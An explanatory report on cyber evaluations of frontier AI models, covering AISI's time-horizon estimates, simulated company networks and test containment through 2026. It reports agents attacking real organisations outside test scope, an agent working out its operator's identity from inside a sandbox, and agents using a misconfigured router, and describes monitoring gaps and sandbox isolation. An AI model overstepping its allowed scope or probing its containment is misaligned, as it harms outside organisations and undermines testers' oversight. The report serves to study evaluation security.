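# Are AI models' hacking abilities growing faster than the security of the organisations that test them?

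## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and how the tests were secured before summer 2026

A cyber evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, run these tests before releasing a new model, and so do government institutes and private contractors. The model usually works as an agent, meaning that software connects it to tools such as a command line and lets it take many steps on its own. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that would stop the public from hacking with the model.

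In 2026 the hacking ability of AI models rose faster than some testers had projected. That summer it emerged that agents in several tests had acted against real organisations outside the exercise. Help Net Security described cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). To help judge whether the models' ability has outgrown the testers' security, this section describes who the testers are, what they do in a test and how they tried to contain it.

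Testers give a powerful model hacking tools to find out the most it can do before outsiders get access to it. Developers need to know this to decide how strong the released product's safeguards must be, and governments need to know it to prepare. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives both reasons. AISI also cautioned that the science was too young for a test to serve as certification. A poor score in a cyber evaluation does not prove that a model is safe, because the testers may have failed to bring out everything it can do.

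### The testers and their relations

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test their own models. With Amazon and Microsoft, they also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that members use the forum to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The main argument for involving outside testers is that a company testing its own product chooses which risks to look for and has a commercial interest in the result.

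In Britain, AI models are tested for hacking ability by AISI, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is not a regulator and does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, so its access can lapse. In September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director confirmed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, though AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The same article cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their next models from AISI until US officials had tested them. By October, AISI was testing the latest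 generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a British minister cited in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and known since autumn 2026 as CAISSI. It also works by voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the company had worked with CAISI for more than a year on cyber and other national-security capabilities. AISI lists pre-release evaluations it ran with the American institute on an Anthropic and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026.

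Testers outside government include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, and contractors such as Irregular, a security company that builds simulated attacks and runs developers' unreleased models through them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes at least thousands of simulations before each release, covering the new model and at least one older model for comparison, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. Irregular supplied test environments to Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer's security during testing therefore depended partly on another company's engineering, and a single faulty environment could affect several developers at once.

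### One evaluation from start to finish

One example is the evaluation that AISI began on 25 July 2026, for which OpenAI (2026) published an outline of the brief. It is also one of the tests in which agents went beyond the exercise. AISI told each agent to act as a cybersecurity expert, break into three connected simulated environments and bring back a "flag". The brief identified the simulated networks that the agent was allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits.

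The flag comes from capture-the-flag tasks, which human hackers play as a sport. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the player connects to a server with a known weakness and can read the flag, a string of characters hidden on the server, only by exploiting that weakness. Hundreds of people have already tried the tasks from public competitions, so testers know how long the first solver took. However, players post their solutions online, where a model may have learned them. AISI also commissioned its own tasks, but then had to find people to attempt them for comparison.

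A model by itself only produces text. Testers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software called a scaffold, which supplies tools, a procedure for prompting the model and a way of recovering from errors. AISI's scaffold runs on Inspect, its open-source testing framework. When the model writes a command, Inspect runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* stresses that both the model and Inspect stay outside the sandbox. Only the commands run inside it, and the sandbox is meant to confine their effects.

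AISI's early tasks needed only a few containers, which are lightweight compartments sharing one machine's operating system, on a flat network where every container could connect to every other. Ghanem found this too easy and too unlike an office network. Real companies run Windows as well as Linux, divide their networks with firewalls, watch for intruders and have many machines that don't help an attacker get any further. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a multi-step attack. It ran them on virtual machines, each of which imitates a complete computer with its own operating system. These gave the testers close control of the network and a fairly safe place to install software with known security flaws.

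Testers limit each attempt with a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write, and therefore how much computing it uses. AISI set a budget of 2.5 million tokens for its timed tasks to keep results comparable between models, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In a study with Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

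Scoring a captured flag is easy because a program only has to check whether the agent returned the right string. But the score is pass or fail, so an agent that completed nine tenths of an attack scores the same as one that never started. Testers therefore add checkpoints along the way or have another model grade the agent's progress. They also repeat the task. The July evaluation, for example, put seven models through two cyber ranges in 122 runs.

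After a test, testers review the transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it gave and the output it got back. Nobody can read everything from hundreds or thousands of runs, so testers scan the transcripts with software and have experts look at a selection. Ghanem describes this reading as a way to find out how far an agent got and where it became stuck. He also hoped it would show how defenders could recognise an AI attacker on their networks. He did not mention stopping an agent during a test as a purpose.

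AISI has only a short time to test a model before its release. In 2024 it planned automated tests lasting a few days, fuller tests lasting one to two weeks and, if those raised concerns, several weeks of work by experts. Ghanem gives the short access period as one reason AISI committed to automation early.

### Why testers removed safeguards and allowed internet access

Developers usually screen the public's use of a frontier model with a cyber classifier, a separate filter that blocks requests or outputs related to hacking. If the classifier stays on during a test, a low score may mean that the model cannot carry out the attack, or only that the classifier stopped it from trying. The score may therefore understate what an attacker who gets past the classifier could do. AISI's 2024 account listed getting around safeguards among the ordinary methods of measuring a model's full ability. AISI's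 *Incident Report* (2026) explains that by 2026 AISI no longer had to get around the classifiers, because developers let it switch them off as a trusted partner.

Realism is also a reason to give models internet access. Human attackers look things up and download tools, and AISI wanted its agents to be able to do the same. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their value without a controlled connection, since the point is to learn what a criminal could do with the model. But OpenAI says that Irregular's capture-the-flag tests of its models were meant to run offline, and that the testers told the models so. AISI left the connection open in its cyber ranges but applied fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. It describes an open connection and disabled classifiers as common practice in the field.

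Turning off a model's classifiers and giving it internet access are each reasonable alone, but together they remove two barriers from the same test. A classifier that blocks hacking for a criminal might also block an agent that has started hacking a stranger's website, and a closed network would keep the agent from reaching the website at all. Without either, outsiders depend on the model's own restraint, the wording of its instructions and whoever happens to be watching. AISI had not told its agents to keep their internet use within bounds. It says that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

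### The testing protocol as it stood

In August 2025, AISI published a method for deciding how much isolation a test needs, along with its sandboxing toolkit. The toolkit classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from breaking out of the sandbox into the machine running it. Network isolation controls what the model can reach over a network, including the internet.

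AISI wrote that the level on each axis should depend on the risk of the test, with more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations requiring more secure sandboxes. A technical lead and a senior official responsible for the risk were to decide the level in each case. The software came in three versions: a simple set of containers for getting started, a larger system of containers for more complex environments, and virtual machines for high-risk work. AISI used all three internally and helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, to adopt the software.

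At the time, AISI's main worry was that an agent might damage infrastructure by accident, but it was already testing whether agents could escape from sandboxes and researching defences against a model that deliberately attacks its sandbox. In March 2026 it published a benchmark for sandbox escapes. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures. In early July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration errors. AISI does not seem to have neglected security, but most of this effort went into the boundary between the agent and its own systems, and an open internet connection exposes other people's systems.

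Monitoring was weaker, as AISI had no system built to watch a cyber evaluation as it ran and block out-of-scope actions. It relied on the general security monitoring of its network, which could raise an alarm about odd traffic after the event, and on reading transcripts once runs had finished. According to Irregular, a live monitor is difficult to build because hacking tests require agents to do suspicious things all the time, and ordinary security software flags nearly all of these actions. The monitor has to detect the same kind of action aimed at the wrong target. In Irregular's own tests, agents acted on the wrong target in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

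It could also be unclear whether a developer or its outside tester was responsible for securing a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* quotes a statement in which Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner for internet access in tests that Anthropic had believed were sealed. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access, isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test, which suggests that much of this had been left to informal understanding.

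### Three comparisons that make the question testable

Hacking ability can be measured roughly by the length of task a model can complete, but security has no such unit, so their growth rates can't be compared directly. Three narrower comparisons are possible.

One way to answer the question is to compare the models' hacking ability with the strength of the isolation. The strongest evidence that ability is ahead would be an agent breaking out of a sandbox that was configured as its testers intended. AISI reports that no agent in its July evaluation tried to break out of the sandbox. An agent that uses a connection its testers left open, on purpose or by mistake, has not defeated any isolation. Ability still matters in that case, because a strong model may do harm through a connection that was safe to leave open for a weaker one.

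Capability may also grow faster than testers revise their protocols. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI's toolkit appeared a little under twelve months before the July evaluation. In that time, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 2.7-fold if it doubles every eight months, or about 5.5-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A yearly review of test security that seems prudent at the slower rate may be too infrequent at the faster one.

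At the end of 2025, AISI's published estimate was that models' hacking abilities doubled every eight months, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported. By February 2026 its internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to ITPro. Meserole argues that nobody should have been surprised, because the spring models continued a trend visible for nearly two years. However, part of his evidence comes from a test of software engineering, not hacking, and he speaks for the developers' own association. If he is right, the testers had fair warning but responded to it poorly. If AISI's figures are the better guide, even a tester who tightened security in step with the published estimate would have fallen behind.

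## Timed tasks: how fast the length of hacking task that models complete has grown

AISI's two estimates, eight months and 4.7 months, are doubling times for the cyber time horizon. This is the length of hacking task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI also ranks tasks by the experience they demand, and reported in December 2025 that models had moved from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience in 2025. Growth rates are calculated from human working time, which is a common unit for all tasks, because nobody knows how many times harder an expert's task is than an apprentice's.

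### From human timings to a horizon

METR developed the method for software engineering, and AISI and others later applied it to hacking. Testers collect tasks of very different lengths and find out how long each takes a skilled person. They run a model on every task and record how often it succeeds. Models usually solve most of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones, so a curve of success rate against task length slopes downwards. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate.

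METR uses a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly fit to yes-or-no outcomes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task and t is the human time for that task. The fitting procedure adjusts a and b until the curve matches the results as closely as possible. For a given b, a higher a means a stronger model. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by exp(b), so a higher b means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.

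To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t. The odds of success are then 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. So a − b·log₂ t must equal 1.386, which gives:

t₈₀ = 2^((a − 1.386) / b)

At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the formula becomes t₅₀ = 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, which makes b about 0.69, a model with odds of four to one on 15-minute tasks has odds of two to one on half-hour tasks and even odds on one-hour tasks. Its horizon is 15 minutes at 80% and an hour at 50%, so a horizon means little without the success rate.

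In *More compute, more capability*, from about the start of July 2026, AISI fits a variant of this curve, "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". A penalty of this kind discourages extreme values of a and b, which can otherwise arise when a model succeeds at almost every task. "Token-censored" appears to mean that a success counts only if the model reaches it within its token budget. To show the uncertainty, AISI draws 1,000 random resamples of its tasks and runs, re-estimates the horizon for each and plots the spread.

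The last step turns horizons into a growth rate. AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H = H₀ · 2^(m/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then and D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model of past results and warns against reading it as a prediction or a fixed law.

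### AISI's tasks and the token cap

AISI described its own version in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises that test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The July analysis plotted 78 of these tasks, each solved by at least one model.

AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest it relied on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for these six. The evidence is therefore weakest for the longest tasks, the range that the newest models have reached.

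If AISI had overestimated the human time for every task by half, every model's horizon would be too long by the same proportion and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors in the times for long tasks alone would distort the trend, because only the newest models solve those tasks. If the tasks listed at eight hours really took four, the models that reach that length would appear one doubling further ahead than they are.

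AISI acknowledges that the cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and the simple agent scaffold both lower the scores. The cap affects long tasks most because they use the most tokens. AISI later said that an hour-long task uses millions. The cap keeps models comparable, and without it recent models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon.

AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. It estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks like those in the suite that take human experts 16 minutes. The 16 minutes don't measure how long the model took, or how long it could keep working on something else.

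### From eight months to 4.7

AISI's eight-month estimate, from November 2025, applied to both the 50% and the 80% success rates. Under the formula, the two should agree if b stays about the same from one model to the next, because both horizons then grow by the same factor. The 4.7-month estimate, from February 2026, covers the 80% horizon since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. These models work through a problem at length before they answer.

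AISI had few models to fit, so it checked whether any single one was responsible for the result. Leaving out one model at a time gave February estimates of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Even doubling every five months means 5.3-fold growth in a year, well above the November rate. The check does not cover the choice of tasks or the curve's start date.

The choice of starting date can greatly change the measured doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which applied METR's method to 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. AISI's May account gives late 2024 as the start of the February curve but gives no starting date for the November one. Some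 of the drop in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 may therefore come from a narrower focus on recent models. The recent rate is still more useful to a tester who has to secure next month's test.

### How far the spring models departed from the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That was a little over six months after the release of Sonnet 4.5. Rounding up to seven months, the 16-minute horizon should have grown to about 29 minutes if it doubled every eight months:

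16 × 2^(7/8) ≈ 29

At a doubling time of 4.7 months it should have reached about 45 minutes:

16 × 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 45

The example is rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may lie somewhat above or below the line that AISI fitted through the best models, but the results were far from either figure. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A horizon of 16 minutes would take almost two years to grow to eight hours at the February rate, and more than three years at the November rate.

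The 80% horizon is estimated from every task in the suite, including short ones that a model can fail, so success on six long tasks does not establish a horizon of eight hours. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, and easily complete others that humans find hard. It leaves open whether the two models' results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

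AISI obtained the May results with a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint did better in AISI's cyber tests than the one AISI had examined before release, and it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated company networks. AISI concludes that a notable jump can happen without a new model release. A tester that reviews its security precautions only when a developer announces a new model could therefore miss such a gain.

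### Why the tasks stopped measuring

The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. Testers can locate it only if the model starts to fail as tasks get longer. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview almost never failed the longest tasks, and no task was longer than 12 hours. AISI therefore can't tell from these results whether the model's success rate would collapse at 15 hours or hold up on tasks that take humans several days.

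AISI's chart, whose vertical axis runs to four days, shows very wide uncertainty above the newest models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as breaking sharply upward from two trend lines, one for the November estimate and one for the February estimate. A reader can safely conclude that the new points lie above both lines, but their exact heights are too uncertain to use in calculating a new doubling time.

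Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve 80% of all possible hacking tasks of this length would solve all six in a random selection about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A perfect score on six tasks is good evidence against a true success rate below about 60%, but weak evidence about whether the rate is 80% or 99%. Running the same six tasks more often would not help much, because it would only show more precisely how the model does on those six.

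Testers have few easy ways to fix this. Raising the token cap would remove the remaining failures. Lowering it would bring failures back, but the test would then mostly measure how efficiently a model uses its tokens. Longer tasks would make it possible to measure horizons again, but an expert would have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a human. AISI announced harder simulated networks, some with active defences. With only two such networks in May, it did not use them to estimate horizons.

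When AISI began its evaluation on 25 July, it knew from its timed tasks that the newest models were ahead of the trend, but it had no reliable figure for how far ahead.

### Estimates from outside AISI

METR's software engineering results are a useful comparison because writing software and hacking draw on related skills. When AISI published its eight-month doubling time in December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described it as similar to METR's findings. By May 2026 both doubling times had shortened. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included.

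The agreement makes it less likely that the fast growth is a quirk of AISI's own tasks. But it is weaker evidence than two unrelated measurements would be, because METR and AISI use the same basic method on largely the same generation of models. It also applies to the period before the spring jump. Including Mythos Preview changes METR's software figure only slightly, so METR's data do not confirm a break as sharp as the one in AISI's hacking tasks.

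Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that took humans between half a second and 25 hours. He found that the length of task that models could complete doubled about every five months. He published this in July 2025, four months before AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI had reason to trust its own figure more, because Peters called his work a rough research note written mainly for his own learning, and in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) he listed single-shot evaluations among its limitations. But his estimate was closer to the one AISI made in February 2026.

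The table gives each estimate with the yearly growth it implies.

| Estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Hacking | About five years to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
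| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The three estimates of doubling time that start in 2024 range from 4.2 to 5.7 months. Estimates over longer periods differ much more. Peters found five months and Lyptus found almost ten, although both used METR's method.

The horizons are even harder to compare between task suites. Peters put the 50% success horizon of the best mid-2025 models at six minutes. Lyptus put it at roughly three hours for two models from early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with two million tokens per task. Together, these figures would mean a 30-fold rise in well under a year, far faster than the trend in either study. Much of the gap must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and how the models were run. A horizon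 is therefore useful for comparing models on the same suite, but it is a poor guide to a model's absolute ability.

### AISI's later figures

AISI revisited time horizons in *More compute, more capability* and estimated that frontier models had a horizon of roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million.

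Two hours is hard to reconcile with the May results, in which Mythos Preview never failed a task of eight hours or more under the same cap. AISI does not explain the difference. The lower number may come from the fitted trend line, which need not pass through the best model. Failures on shorter tasks could also lower a model's curve, and the penalty in the fit could limit an estimate that would otherwise rise sharply. Two hours is still well above the 45 minutes in the worked example, so even the cautious figure puts the frontier ahead of the February trend.

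AISI's blog has no other title about time horizons between the May post and late November 2026. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that progress since April had been "striking" and that there was no evidence of a coming slowdown. AISI based that view on an attack that took a model more than five hours, in a network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing.

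## Simulated company networks: from partial attacks to a hardened network in 2026

The network that OpenAI's two models solved, Zero Energy, is the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI runs ranges alongside its timed tasks because attacking a whole network involves problems that a single task leaves out. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent knows a weakness exists and can stop once it has exploited it. In a range, it has to choose among many machines, most of which lead nowhere, and use what it gains on one to reach the next. It also has to notice when a line of attack has failed and try another, perhaps using information it collected hours earlier.

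### Why a chain of steps is harder than its parts

A long attack can fail at any step, so a model that is good at every step may still rarely finish. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting past each of n steps, and each step depends on the one before. Its chance of finishing is:

P = pⁿ

The Last Ones, one of the two ranges that AISI had in spring 2026, has 32 steps. A model that got past each step 80% of the time, the success rate AISI uses for its time horizons, would finish fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 95% per step it would finish about 19% of attempts, and at 99% about 72%. A sudden jump in completed attacks can therefore come from a modest gain in reliability at each step.

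The formula is a simplification, because some steps are harder than others and an agent that fails can try again. It works best if p is the chance of getting past a step, including retries. Recovering from failure raises p, but retries use up tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges, 40 times the cap on its timed tasks, and thought even larger budgets would probably improve the results.

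### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In The Last Ones, the agent attacks a simulated corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI describes this range and its second one, Cooling Tower, as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has initial access. Ghanem spoke in February 2025 of including defensive tools in AISI's ranges, but in May 2026 AISI still listed active defences among its plans.

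In March 2026 AISI published a study of seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. No model finished either one. The July evaluation, which also covered seven models and two ranges, was a separate study. When no model can finish a range, testers can compare models by the average number of steps they complete with a given number of tokens, although this counts an easy early step the same as a hard late one.

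Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In AISI's April evaluation, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. This implies that the seven unfinished attempts got more than halfway on average, completing about 18 steps each. AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" but added that cyber performance had already been improving rapidly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

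By May AISI had tested the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. By the formula, a model would double its completion rate from 30% to 60% by cutting its chance of getting stuck at each step from 3.7% to 1.6%.

Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint was better at this range. The two versions finished nine of 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, the newer one would still account for at least six of those nine by chance about 18% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower strengthen the case for a real improvement. No model had solved that range before, and the newer checkpoint solved it in three of ten attempts.

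It is hard to estimate how long either range would take a human. Computing quotes a description saying that the work Mythos Preview did would take human professionals "days", which is much vaguer than the timings for AISI's shorter tasks. But in May the ranges still distinguished between the best models, while the longest timed tasks no longer did.

### Zero Energy, a network without a planted way in

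After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber security. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, a US security company. On the company's page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's earlier multi-step research. Because the old and new ranges share a designer, success on both is weaker evidence than success on networks built by unrelated teams.

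Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes Zero Energy as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no hints.

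In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak path for the models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find and exploit a path of their own in a network whose security design experts had reviewed. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal.

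AISI did not plant a route through the range, so it could not know in advance whether the range had a solution. If every model had failed, the cause might have been weak models or a secure network. Success is easier to interpret, because a model can't have solved the range by recognising the kind of puzzle its designers liked to set. But AISI has no intended sequence of steps against which to measure partial progress, and no ready figure for how long a human would take, since an expert would first have to find a way in.

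AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

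Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve this network. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs took place in the same network and shared any faults it had, so they can't show how often the model would succeed in another company's network.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on its individual network-attack challenges of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Irregular's challenges were too easy to separate the two models by much, whereas a long attack that counts only if it succeeds completely can turn a moderate difference in skill into the largest possible difference in score. Neither test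 therefore shows how large the improvement is.

The median time fell by nearly two thirds and the cost by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Some of the gain may have little to do with hacking skill, because running time also depends on how fast a developer's computers generate text, and AISI calculated the costs from OpenAI's public prices. An attacker would still benefit from a faster and cheaper model, whatever the reason for the improvement.

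The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token cap of the timed tasks, AISI would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure. Long runs also matter for the testers' own security, because a test that lasts 15 or 42 hours continues overnight and one person cannot follow several at once. Staff who read the transcripts only afterwards could discover a problem more than a day after it began.

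Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. It also matters for containment, because blocking only the routes that staff have thought of does not protect a tester against a route that an agent works out for itself.

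AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. If it finished its five months of work on the range shortly before that, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model able to solve the range, while AISI was still building it. At the February doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete would slightly more than double in five months. A range that is well beyond models when its designers start work may therefore be solvable by the time they finish.

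### What the set-up made easier

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it usually does, so the results are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get the models to do. But they are directly relevant to the security of testing, because testers normally disable safeguards.

Zero Energy had automated security software, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms or cut off an intruder. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and more than five to notice the fastest. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of a security team is important. On its challenges in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was hardly any better at staying hidden, although it had improved elsewhere.

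AISI also turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked poorly in virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with all its protections on and its software up to date would have been a harder target, although AISI's results can't show by how much.

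The goal was also narrow, since an agent only had to obtain one administrator credential, whereas a real attacker would usually go on to steal data or disrupt the business. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company. The absence of both probably made Zero Energy harder to break into than many real networks, because users make mistakes and old systems have known flaws.

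The most awkward caveat is that the testers misconfigured a router, which let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first. In a statement quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says the agents began "from a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. Security testers use this term for exercises that start after an intruder has got in.

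Because of the error, Zero Energy did not test whether the models could break into a hardened company from outside. The error affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because the agent also began with initial access there. The extra access was not enough by itself to solve the range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it presumably had the same access, since the fault was in the range's own router.

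The same error is also evidence about how well testers can secure a network. AISI had spent five months on this network with a specialist company, and the NCSC had helped review the security design. According to Diario TI, AISI missed the router fault in its own review. The agents then used it. Reviewers can approve a sound design but miss a mistake in how it was implemented, and the same kind of mistake can occur in the systems used to contain a test.

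That comparison has limits. The fault was inside the exercise, and AISI ran all the tests with the internet off. It also monitored the agents separately to keep them within bounds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. A misconfigured router in the range could make a test easier without giving the agent a path to a stranger's computer. Zero Energy supports the view that testers should expect some settings to be wrong and put independent barriers behind them, but it does not show that AISI's barriers in November were too weak.

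Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra than the Zero Energy scores might suggest. It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, but that its observed abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened because of its design, but the network had missing protections, a faulty router and no defenders. Irregular may also have meant something stricter by "fully hardened". It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-6 Astra can defeat a well-designed network with some gaps, which is still a much harder target than the undefended ranges used in the spring.

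### What AISI and the NCSC conclude

AISI concludes that both Astra models can autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack path. It sees this as evidence of a rapid advance since April. It treats the results as a minimum because better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. AISI also says the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

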